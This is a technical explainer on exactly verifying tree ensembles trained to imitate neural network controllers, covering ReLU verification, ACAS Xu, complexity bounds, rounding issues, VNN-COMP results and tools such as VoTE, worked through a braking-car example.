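# Verifying tree ensembles as stand-ins for neural network controllers

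## What is being verified, and what does the tree ensemble stand in for?

A neural network controller is a trained function that maps a machine's current state to its next action. Formally verifying it means proving that the action satisfies a safety rule for every state in a stated range. Such proofs take a lot of computation for neural networks. One response is to train an ensemble of decision trees to copy the network over its whole input range, and then verify the trees. What this proves about the machine depends on whether the trees or the network controls it.

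### Controllers and ReLU networks

A state is a list of numbers. In cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the action is a sideways push on the cart. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward, a controller is usually called a "policy". *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines a policy as a function from states to actions.

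ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a much-studied example. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes its network as taking in the speeds of the two aircraft, the angles and distance between them, and the previous action. The network then scores five options: left, right, strong left, strong right, or nothing.

Most verification methods assume a ReLU network. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and then keeps the positive part: a result of 3 stays 3, and a result of −3 becomes 0. That last step is the function max(0, z), the "rectified linear unit" that gives the network its name. The units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and the final layer produces one score per action. The controller takes the action with the highest score. (ACAS Xu takes the lowest, which amounts to the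 same thing with the signs flipped.)

Here is a constructed example, small enough to check by hand. A car approaches an obstacle. Its state has two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle, from 0 to 40, and the speed v, from 0 to 20. The two actions are brake and coast. The network has two ReLU units:

- h1 = max(0, v − d/2), the score for braking
- h2 = max(0, d/2 − v), the score for coasting

If the scores tie, the car coasts. At d = 20 and v = 14 the scores are 4 and 0, so the car brakes. In general, the car brakes exactly when v exceeds d/2, because that is when h1 is the larger score. Real controllers rarely reduce to a single rule this short. The ACAS Xu network that researchers first verified has 300 units in six layers (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*).

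### Rules about one answer, rules about a whole run

An input-output rule is a requirement on the controller's output for every input in a stated region. Albarghouthi writes such rules in two parts, a precondition that fixes the region and a postcondition that the output must meet. For instance, if there is an obstacle to the right of a robot, the output must not be "right". One ACAS Xu rule requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and moving slowly while the aircraft itself flies fast.

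The braking car has a rule of the same kind, R1, which requires braking whenever d is at most 10 and v is at least 6. The network satisfies R1. It brakes when v − d/2 is positive, and within the region this value is lowest where v is smallest and d is largest, at d = 10 and v = 6. The value there is 6 − 5 = 1, so the network brakes everywhere in the region.

R1 does not guarantee that the car stops in time. At d = 10 and v = 20, the network brakes, as R1 requires, but the car still hits the obstacle if it needs a distance of 30 to stop from that speed. "The car never hits the obstacle" is a closed-loop property, meaning a requirement on the sequence of states as the controller acts on its environment, the environment responds, and the controller acts again. Proving such a property requires a model of the environment as well as the controller.

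*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) gives the two common forms of closed-loop property. An invariance property requires every run from every permitted start state to stay inside a safe set for n steps, as when the pole must never fall. A bounded reachability property requires every run to enter a goal set within n steps, and the paper's example is an underpowered car that has to rock its way out of a valley. An input-output rule covers a single decision by the controller, but a closed-loop property over 200 steps covers 200 successive decisions, and an early one can determine which states the controller faces later.

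Neither form helps if the rule is badly chosen. R1 does not cover a car at d = 11, so a proof of R1 won't either. Albarghouthi is among those who think writing the specification is harder than verifying it.

### Testing, proof and counterexamples

The ordinary way to check a network is to run it on a finite set of inputs and hope that it behaves similarly on the rest. Suppose R1 had required braking from v = 4.9 upwards instead of 6. The network would violate that rule, but only in a triangle of states with corners at (d, v) = (9.8, 4.9), (10, 4.9) and (10, 5). This triangle is about 1/15,000 of the region the altered rule covers, so a thousand tests at uniformly random states in that region would have about a 94% chance of missing it entirely.

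Any state inside the triangle is a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. For a closed-loop property, the counterexample is a run. Anyone can easily check a claimed counterexample to an input-output rule by feeding the input to the controller and looking at the output, but a claim that no counterexample exists needs a proof.

A verifier is the program that looks for such proofs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by always answering "unknown", and completeness alone by always answering "true". A less trivial example is a search for counterexamples that returns "true" when it finds none, which is complete but unsound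 because it may have missed one.

The opposite compromise is common in serious tools. The verifier of König and colleagues computes regions that contain every state the system can reach but may be somewhat too large. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm caused by states the system can't reach. An exact verification method is both sound and complete, so given enough time it either proves the property or returns a true counterexample.

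Exact methods usually hand the work to a general-purpose solver, of which three kinds come up repeatedly.

- A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist.
- An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) does the same for formulas whose building blocks can be richer statements, such as linear inequalities between real numbers.
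- A mixed-integer solver looks for the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers.

The verifier encodes the controller together with the negation of the rule. For R1, the solver would receive d ≤ 10, v ≥ 6 and v ≤ d/2, where the last is the condition for coasting. The first and third imply v ≤ 5, which contradicts the second, so no counterexample exists and R1 holds. With hundreds of ReLU units, the same check becomes a large search. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver built specifically for ReLU networks and tried it on ACAS Xu.

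The proofs usually concern a function on exact real numbers, but the machine computes with rounded ones, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that pass verification but misbehave when deployed on particular hardware or software. Tree verifiers must also account for rounding. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use the same 32-bit numbers and order of summation as the software that trains their trees.

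### Trees and ensembles of trees

A decision tree is a nested series of threshold tests on single inputs. For example, a tree for the car might first test whether d is at most 10. If it isn't, the car coasts. If it is, the tree tests whether v is at least 6, and the car brakes if so and coasts otherwise. Each end point of the tree is called a leaf, and every state leads to exactly one leaf.

Because each test compares one input with one number, the states that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, called the leaf box. In this tree, the braking leaf's box covers d from 0 to 10 and v from 6 to 20. This is also the region of R1, so inspecting the tree is enough to prove that it satisfies the rule. The network's own boundary is the slanted line v = d/2, which even a bigger tree can only approximate with a staircase of box edges.

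A single large tree tends to fit its training data too closely and do worse on new data. The usual remedy is a tree ensemble, in which each leaf holds a number, or one number per action, and the model combines the numbers from all its trees.

A random forest averages the outputs of its trees. Training gives each tree a random part of the data and of the input variables, so that the trees do not all make the same mistakes. Gradient boosting adds the outputs instead, and builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees are typically shallow, with perhaps 2 to 10 tests from top to bottom. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that the two kinds of model are nearly the same once trained. Both sum over their trees and then apply a simple final step, and a controller built from either takes the action with the highest total score.

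The relevant object for verification is the leaf combination, a choice of one leaf from each tree. It determines the output, but many combinations can never occur. For example, if one tree has a leaf for x ≤ 0 and another has a leaf for x > 5, no input reaches both. A leaf combination is feasible if its leaf boxes share a point.

### Teacher, surrogate, fidelity

When a tree ensemble is trained to copy a neural network, the network is called the teacher and the ensemble the surrogate. The basic procedure is to collect states, label each with the teacher's action, and fit the trees to the labels. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish empirical surrogates, which must agree with the teacher only on a finite set of inputs, from faithful ones, which must agree everywhere in the domain of interest. Surrogates fitted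 to sampled states in this way are empirical.

Fidelity measures the agreement. It is the share of states, under a stated distribution, on which surrogate and teacher choose the same action:

fidelity = P(surrogate(s) = teacher(s)), with the state s drawn from the distribution D.

In practice, people estimate fidelity on a held-out sample. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the right answers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) separates the two because copying the teacher's mistakes increases a surrogate's fidelity.

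Fidelity depends heavily on the distribution of states, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) also points out for surrogates in general, so a fidelity figure without its distribution is close to meaningless. In the braking example, the full state space has an area of 40 × 20 = 800. The network brakes on 400 of this, and the three-leaf tree above brakes on 140, all of it inside the network's 400. They disagree on the remaining 260, so under a uniform distribution the tree's fidelity is 540/800, or 67.5%. If states are drawn only from d ≤ 10, the same tree scores 82.5%.

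Much of the surrogate literature is about explanation, where the surrogate is often local, meaning that it imitates the teacher only near one input, to explain one decision. According to *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), the appeal is that a small region is easier to model, since even a straight line can follow a complicated boundary for a short stretch. A local surrogate is little use for checking a safety rule, because an explanation of why the network brakes at d = 12 and v = 9 doesn't show what it does at d = 2, which R1 also covers. Verification needs a global surrogate, which is one model for the whole input range.

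### Replacing the network, or studying it

Bastani and colleagues used neural networks only to train the decision trees that replaced them. They distilled networks for cart-pole and for versions of the video game Pong into single trees that matched the networks' performance, then verified the trees. For a toy version of Pong, the verifier first found a way for the tree to lose. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they proved that the tree never loses. The network's behaviour no longer mattered, because the tree played the game. König and colleagues go further and train the tree directly, without a network to learn from.

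Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, kept neural networks as the controllers for small teams of simulated drones and used decision trees as a readable model of them. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9% for a team of five. Farooq and Iqbal checked safety properties on a probabilistic model built from the trees, and they state that they verify an abstraction and "not neural policies directly". They then simulated the networks to test whether the results carried over.

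The three-leaf tree shows why that extra step is necessary. It is easy to prove that the tree never brakes when d is more than 10, because its only braking leaf covers no distances above 10. This proof applies to a car controlled by the tree, but not to one controlled by the network, which brakes at d = 12 and v = 20.

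## Why are trees easier to verify than neural networks?

Trees are easier to verify than neural networks mainly because exact verification takes less computation. Exact verifiers also exist for ReLU networks, and have since at least 2017, when Reluplex verified networks for ACAS Xu.

Besides SMT solvers like Reluplex, Szász and colleagues describe two other routes to an exact answer. One is to give the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with an extra variable a for each ReLU unit that must be either 0 or 1. Suppose the sum z entering the unit always lies between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive. Four linear constraints on the output y then reproduce the unit exactly:

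y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The other method is branch and bound, which the fastest current tools use. The verifier computes a quick, possibly loose bound on the network's output over the whole region. If the bound proves the rule, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, for instance by assuming a unit is on in one part and off in the other, and tries again on each part.

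### Checking a single tree

To check a rule on a single decision tree, the verifier lists the leaves, intersects each leaf's box with the rule's region, and reads off that leaf's action if the intersection isn't empty. The rule holds exactly when all of those actions are allowed. The earlier check of the three-leaf braking tree against R1 is an example.

The boxes take little computation because each test moves only one side of a box. The root's box is the whole input space. If the root tests whether the speed is at most 6, its left child's box is the part of that space where the speed is at most 6, and its right child's box is the rest.

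Much of the theory concerns robustness, a rule that requires the action to stay the same for every state within a given distance of some state x. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that checking this rule exactly for a tree with n nodes and d inputs takes O(nd) time, which is at most proportional to n times d. (From here on, d is the number of inputs, not the car's distance.) For each leaf with a different action, the method calculates how far x must move to enter the leaf's box. The gap on each input is zero if x is already within the box's interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end. The largest gap is the distance to the box, and the smallest such distance over these leaves is the smallest change that can alter the action.

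The three-leaf tree coasts when the car is at distance 13 with speed 4. Its only braking leaf covers distances up to 10 and speeds from 6, so the gaps are 3 in distance and 2 in speed. Both gaps must be closed before the tree brakes, so it coasts at every state whose distance and speed each differ from the car's by less than 3. Chen and colleagues reduce the time to O(n) by calculating these gaps during the walk through the tree.

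### Checking a ReLU network

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs 0. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function. The states that produce the pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides that can lie at any angle. To check a rule in one of these regions, a verifier solves a linear program, which maximises a linear function (here, the amount by which a forbidden action's score exceeds a permitted one's) under linear constraints. A single linear program is easy to solve, but the 300 units of ACAS Xu allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

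Most patterns never occur. The braking network has two units and so four possible patterns, but only two cover any area, one where the car brakes and one where it coasts. The units are never both on, and they are both off only along the line between the two areas. ACAS Xu has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Fifty flat cuts divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, and each later layer can cut every existing piece into at most that many again. The network therefore has at most about 1.8 × 10^38 regions, far fewer than 2^300 but still far too many to list.

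No known method avoids such growth in general. Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast way of always finding one would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast solution, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact construction that turns such a formula into a network. The formula has m clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLU units for each clause. Three of the units add 1/3 for every true statement, and the fourth subtracts any surplus, so a clause contributes 1/3 if it is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Fractional inputs never give a higher output than the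 best choice of 0s and 1s, so the highest possible output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. A method that could quickly prove that the output stays below m/3 could therefore quickly prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

Soltanalian shows that networks like this remain hard to verify after random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) is added to every weight, even if they have only one hidden layer. Unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every network disturbed in this way. This result concerns the worst starting networks, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

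Smooth activation functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, make verification harder because the network no longer has linear pieces. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), verifying networks with broad classes of curved activation functions is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Computer scientists generally believe that deciding this is harder than solving any NP-complete problem.

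Attempts to verify smooth networks have had mixed results. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that one team failed to verify a non-linear network that balanced an inverted pendulum, while another succeeded with sigmoid controllers after rewriting them as differential equations. A tree surrogate avoids this difficulty because each leaf is a box with a constant output, whatever activation function the teacher network uses.

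### Why an ensemble is harder than its trees

Checking robustness is NP-complete for tree ensembles too. An example in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) shows why checking the trees one at a time isn't enough. Three trees decide an answer by majority vote, and the input is 11 but may be off by 2 in either direction. The first tree is wrong if the input is 10 or below, the second is wrong if it is above 12, and the third is right for every input from 9 to 13. The first two trees each fail the check individually, but no input makes both wrong, so the majority is always right.

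A verifier therefore has to work out which combinations of leaves a single input can reach. With K trees of n leaves each, there are n^K possible combinations.

Calzavara and colleagues note that the problem largely stays hard even when every tree in the ensemble has only one test. The exception is when the allowed inputs form a box, meaning each input can vary within its own range regardless of the others. Each one-test tree reads a single input, so the verifier can find the worst value of each input separately and add up the results. This doesn't work when a rule limits the total change across inputs, because changing one input more leaves less change for the others.

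Some larger ensembles are also easy to check. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble "large-spread" if thresholds on the same input in different trees are always more than twice the permitted change apart. No input can then cross two such thresholds, which rules out the kind of conflict in the voting example. With a permitted change of 2, the thresholds of 10 and 12 are too close, but 12 and 17 are far enough apart. Checking the robustness of a large-spread ensemble takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total.

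Calzavara and colleagues obtain large-spread ensembles by pruning ordinary ones, which reduces accuracy somewhat. The approach suits small disturbances around one state. It helps little with a rule like R1, whose region covers so much of the input range that the ensemble could have very few thresholds.

### What boxes make easier

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and an ensemble still has practical advantages over a network. Its output is constant wherever the boxes of a leaf combination overlap, so the verifier only has to add K numbers for each action and compare the totals, without solving a linear program. Finding the overlap is also easy. For each input, the verifier takes the largest lower end and the smallest upper end of the boxes' intervals. The boxes share a point if the lower value is below the upper one on every input.

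If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all the boxes share a point. Chen and colleagues build their method for ensembles on this property, which can be proved one input at a time. On each input, the interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, so the values between the latest start and the earliest end belong to every interval. Picking such a value for each input gives a point that lies in all the boxes. A combination of leaves is therefore feasible exactly when every two of its leaves have overlapping boxes.

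The conditions for ReLU units to be on or off don't have this property, because their boundaries can slant. For example, any two of the conditions x ≥ 0.6, y ≥ 0.6 and x + y ≤ 1 are compatible, but no point satisfies all three, since the first two require x + y to be at least 1.2. Checking pairs of units is therefore not enough for a network.

Each tree in an ensemble also tests the original inputs directly, and the ensemble adds up the trees' outputs. In a network, whether a unit in the fourth layer is on depends on the three layers before it, so a verifier that estimates the range of each unit in turn can pass errors from one layer to the next. Suppose two units always output the same number as each other, between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a calculation that only tracks their ranges puts it between −1 and 1, and the next layer's estimate starts from that inflated range.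 A verifier can make the same sort of error when it adds up the highest and lowest leaf values of separate trees, but that error occurs in a single sum and doesn't pass through further layers.

### Why few inputs help

Chen and colleagues represent the leaves of all the trees as points in a graph, and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. By the pairwise property, a feasible leaf combination is a set of K leaves that are all connected to one another. Graphs built from boxes in d dimensions can contain only a limited number of such sets. This leads to an upper bound on the time for exact verification with K trees, at most n leaves per tree and d inputs:

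min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

The theorem is about robustness, but the argument only requires the rule's region to be a box, so it also applies to rules like R1.

An ensemble of K trees with n leaves each has n^K leaf combinations, but with d inputs, at most (2Kn)^d of them can be feasible. This is because extending every threshold across the whole input space divides it into grid cells, and the ensemble's output is constant within each cell. Adding trees adds grid lines, but with five inputs the number of cells grows only as the fifth power of the number of lines.

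For an ensemble of 20 trees with 32 leaves each and five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, n^K is about 1.3 × 10^30 and (2Kn)^d is about 3.4 × 10^15, ignoring the constants hidden in the O notation. The trees have 620 thresholds in total, so the grid has at most 125^5 cells, or about 30 billion. With ten or more inputs, n^K becomes the smaller term for this ensemble, and limiting the number of inputs no longer helps. Controllers that read a handful of measurements have few enough inputs to benefit, but those that read raw images do not. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani likewise found exact verification practical for low-dimensional data, with up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20, but ran into limits with high-dimensional data.

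ReLU networks benefit from having few inputs too. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an exact method that lists a network's linear regions layer by layer and solves linear programs in each. It takes

n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N)

time, where n is now the number of units in the widest layer, ℓ − 1 is the number of hidden layers, and poly(N) is some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For a fixed number of layers and inputs this is polynomial, just as it is for trees. But the number of layers multiplies the number of inputs in the exponent. For ACAS Xu the exponent is 6 × 5 = 30, compared with 5 for an ensemble with the same inputs, however many trees it has.

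Froese and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs if the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers if the number of inputs is fixed. Small weights and sparse connections don't remove the difficulty.

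Verifying a neural network of unbounded depth is NP-hard even when the network has a single input. Bournez and colleagues show that this holds even with only four units per layer. The problem is easy with one unit per layer and remains open for two or three. Verifying a tree ensemble with a single input is trivial. An ensemble of K trees with at most n leaves each has at most K(n − 1) thresholds, so a verifier can sort them and evaluate the ensemble once in each interval.

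This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of trees. A deep network can fold its input range repeatedly, so adding a few units can double the number of linear pieces. An ensemble that copies all of those pieces needs enough leaves to distinguish them, so n may become enormous. The difficulty then moves from verifying the surrogate to building it.

### Rounding errors

These results assume exact arithmetic. Rounding errors barely affect a single tree, because it only compares inputs with stored thresholds. An ensemble also adds its leaf values, and rounding can change the chosen action if two totals are nearly equal. The concerns Szász and colleagues raise about neural networks therefore apply to ensembles as well. Their proofs are about sums of constants, which is what an ensemble computes once the input has reached its leaves.

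A verifier can bound the exact sum and still miss the rounded sum that the machine computes. Interval arithmetic, for instance, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which guarantees bounds on the exact sum but not necessarily on the rounded sum produced by adding the terms in a different order. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound under those conditions.

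Ensembles are easier to protect from rounding errors. If the software adds the leaf values in a fixed order, each leaf combination has only one rounded total, which the verifier can compute the same way the machine does. In a network, the rounding errors vary with the input and pass through several layers. ACAS Xu has about 13,000 weights, each used in a multiplication and a sum. An ensemble could also store its leaf values as integers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as they don't overflow. Szász and colleagues mention a related option for networks, fixed-point arithmetic, which allows the rounding error to be bounded.

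The verifier's own arithmetic is a separate risk. Some mixed-integer solvers use heuristics that can break soundness, and encoding a tree ensemble instead of a network doesn't remove that problem.

Rounding makes even counterexamples harder to check. At VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Under the current rules, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the input must lie exactly in the permitted region, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed reference program. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result doesn't count against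 tools that gave the opposite answer.

### How far network verifiers have come

The progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 checks on 45 ACAS Xu networks. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds on each of the first ten, using branch and bound on a machine with a graphics processor. For a controller of this size, the difficulty of checking an input-output rule is no longer much of a reason to replace the network with trees.

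Other benchmarks were harder. The table shows the share of checks that each of the top three tools decided correctly, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Checks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 100% | 89% | 83% |
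| Vision transformers | 200 | 62% | 56% | 35% |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 60 | 63% | 55% | 27% |

The quadrotor benchmark is the most relevant to control. It includes a small network that imitates the aircraft's motion, and the tools have to verify a condition for the controller to keep the aircraft stable. Two tools decided every case and no other decided more than 11%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of verifier. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has 138 million, but its properties concern small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel, rather than the whole input range. The last benchmark in the table has far smaller networks, but its cases were deliberately chosen to include some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

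A high score isn't always good evidence that a tool is sound. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, far more than the winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such answers, α,β-CROWN had one alongside 3,164 correct ones, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Tools lost 150 points for each such answer and gained 10 for each correct one. The organisers can detect a false claim that no counterexample exists only if another tool finds a valid one or the answer is known in advance. They eventually aim to require tools to supply a proof with every such claim.

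## How is a tree ensemble verified exactly?

An exact verifier for a tree ensemble searches for a feasible leaf combination that overlaps the rule's region and leads to a forbidden action. Any state in the overlap is a counterexample. If no such combination exists, the rule holds. Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking the combinations one at a time.

Two small trees for the braking car have few enough combinations to check by hand. Tree 1 looks only at the distance d, and gives +1 if d is below 8, −1 from 8 up to 24, and −3 from 24. Tree 2 looks only at the speed v, and gives −2 if v is below 4, 0 from 4 up to 12, and +2 from 12. The car brakes if the sum is positive and coasts otherwise. Because the trees read different inputs, all nine leaf combinations are feasible:

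| | d below 8 | d from 8 up to 24 | d from 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v below 4 | −1, coast | −3, coast | −5, coast |
| v from 4 up to 12 | +1, brake | −1, coast | −3, coast |
| v from 12 | +3, brake | +1, brake | −1, coast |

R1 requires braking whenever d is at most 10 and v is at least 6. That region overlaps four of the nine boxes, and the car brakes in three of them. In the fourth, where d is between 8 and 10 and v is from 6 up to 12, the sum is −1 and the car coasts. The state d = 9, v = 7 is therefore a counterexample. The original network brakes there because 7 is more than half of 9, so the fault comes from the trees. The fault covers 12 of the region's 140 units of area, or about 8.6%. Raising Tree 1's first threshold from 8 to anything above 10 would fix it.

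### Bounding and splitting

VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, begins with a quick test that adds up each tree's smallest leaf value to get a lower bound on the sum, and each tree's largest to get an upper bound. Within R1's region, Tree 1 gives −1 or +1 and Tree 2 gives 0 or +2, so the sum lies between −1 and 3. These bounds don't settle R1, but they do settle some other rules. For example, when d is at least 24, Tree 1 always gives −3 and Tree 2 gives at most +2, so the car never brakes there.

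The bounds can be too wide if several trees use the same input. Suppose a third tree gives 0 if d is below 16 and +1 otherwise. The largest leaves now add up to 4, but the true maximum is still 3, because Tree 1 gives +1 only when d is below 8 and the third tree gives +1 only when d is at least 16.

Boosted classifiers often pass their totals through the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove that the bounds VoTE uses are sound for any final step that never lowers an output when the scores rise. Raising one action's score lowers the softmax probabilities of the others, so softmax doesn't meet this condition, although they say it does. This needn't matter for a controller, because softmax keeps the actions in the same order and a verifier can compare the raw scores instead.

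When the bounds don't settle a rule, the original version of VoTE lists the ensemble's equivalence classes, which are the boxes of states that reach the same leaf in every tree. It starts with the whole region and a total of 0. The first tree's tests cut the region into pieces, and VoTE adds each leaf's value to the total for its piece before passing the piece to the next tree. If a piece contains no states, its combination of leaves is infeasible, and VoTE skips every longer combination that includes it. With the third tree added, the braking ensemble has 18 leaf combinations, of which 12 are feasible. After the last tree, VoTE checks each piece's total against the rule and stops at the first violation.

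At each test, VoTE follows the smaller piece first because it is more likely to run out of states soon. Compared with always going left, this made checks on random forests 1.3 to 2.5 times faster in a problem with six inputs. In one with 784 inputs, checks were about 3 to 12 times faster, depending on the ensemble.

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a later version that alternates between computing bounds and splitting. The algorithm computes bounds for the current region and checks whether they prove or disprove the rule. If they do neither, it picks a tree that it hasn't used yet, splits the region along that tree's leaves and repeats the process on each part.

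For R1, the first bounds of −1 and 3 don't settle whether the rule holds, so the algorithm splits by Tree 1. Where d is below 8, the sum is between 1 and 3, which proves the rule for that part without splitting by Tree 2. Where d is between 8 and 10, the sum is between −1 and 1, so the algorithm also splits by Tree 2. This produces the box with a sum of −1, and the algorithm returns a counterexample. The splitting goes no deeper than the number of trees, so memory use grows only in proportion to that number.

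### Merging trees in a graph

In the graph of overlapping leaves that Chen and colleagues use, each feasible combination of leaves forms a clique, or fully connected set. To list the cliques, the method first finds every overlapping pair of leaves between the first two trees. Each pair overlaps in a box, so the method can treat the pairs as the leaves of a single merged tree. It then merges that tree with the third one, and so on.

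Merging all the trees gives an exact answer but takes too long for large ensembles. Chen and colleagues therefore merge trees in small groups and add up the largest leaf value of each group. In the three-tree braking example, merging the two trees that use the distance gives four leaves with values 1, −1, 0 and −2. The largest is 1, and adding Tree 2's maximum of 2 gives a bound of 3, compared with 4 without merging. Larger groups give tighter bounds. The user can stop early and keep the latest bound, which can prove a rule but can't disprove it.

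On an ensemble of 200 boosted trees trained to classify handwritten digits robustly, this took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for an exact mixed-integer method. The bounds proved that 78% of the test images kept their correct label when every pixel could change by up to 0.2.

### Handing the trees to a solver

The mixed-integer method in that comparison comes from a 2016 paper by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph. A mixed-integer program for trees needs no variables for the inputs themselves, because the trees' output depends only on which side of each threshold the state is on.

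For the two braking trees, let a₈ be 1 if d is below 8 and 0 otherwise, and define a₂₄, b₄ and b₁₂ in the same way for the other distance threshold and the two speed thresholds. A distance below 8 is also below 24, so a₈ ≤ a₂₄, and likewise b₄ ≤ b₁₂. Tree 1's output is then 2a₈ + 2a₂₄ − 3, and Tree 2's is 2 − 2b₄ − 2b₁₂. Inside R1's region, d is always below 24 and v is never below 4, which fixes a₂₄ at 1 and b₄ at 0. The sum of the two trees becomes

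2a₈ − 2b₁₂ + 1

and the solver looks for its lowest value. This is −1, at a₈ = 0 and b₁₂ = 1, which means a distance of at least 8 and a speed below 12. The solver has found the same faulty box.

Trees with several tests in a row also need a variable for each leaf. In each tree, one constraint makes the leaf variables add up to 1, and others hold a leaf's variable at 0 unless every test on the path to it has the result that leads there. If the variables may also take fractions between 0 and 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve but gives only a bound, generally looser than the one Chen and colleagues obtain by merging trees.

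Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, removes the arithmetic altogether. His Tree Ensemble Accreditor handles ensembles in which each tree casts one vote and the option with the most votes wins. This allows him to write the whole ensemble as a formula for a SAT solver, using four kinds of true-or-false variable:

- A threshold variable is true if the input is at or below the threshold. Clauses such as "if d is at most 8, then d is at most 24" keep the thresholds in order, which excludes infeasible leaf combinations.
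- A node variable is true if the state reaches that node. The root's variable is always true. A left child's is true exactly when its parent's variable and the threshold variable are both true, and a right child's when the parent's is true and the threshold's is false.
- A vote variable is true if a given tree votes for a given option. It follows from the leaf that the state reaches.
- A counting variable is true if at least j of the first m trees vote for a given option.

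The counting variables build on each other. For example, at least two of the first three trees vote to brake if the first two both do, or if one of them and the third do. For each option, the number of counting variables grows with the square of the number of trees.

Gisolfi then adds clauses that restrict the inputs to the rule's region and require a forbidden output. If the formula has a solution, the threshold variables describe a box of counterexamples. If it has none, the rule holds. SAT solvers work well on such formulas partly because, when a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that stops it from making the same choices again. One such clause can rule out many leaf combinations that VoTE would have to visit separately.

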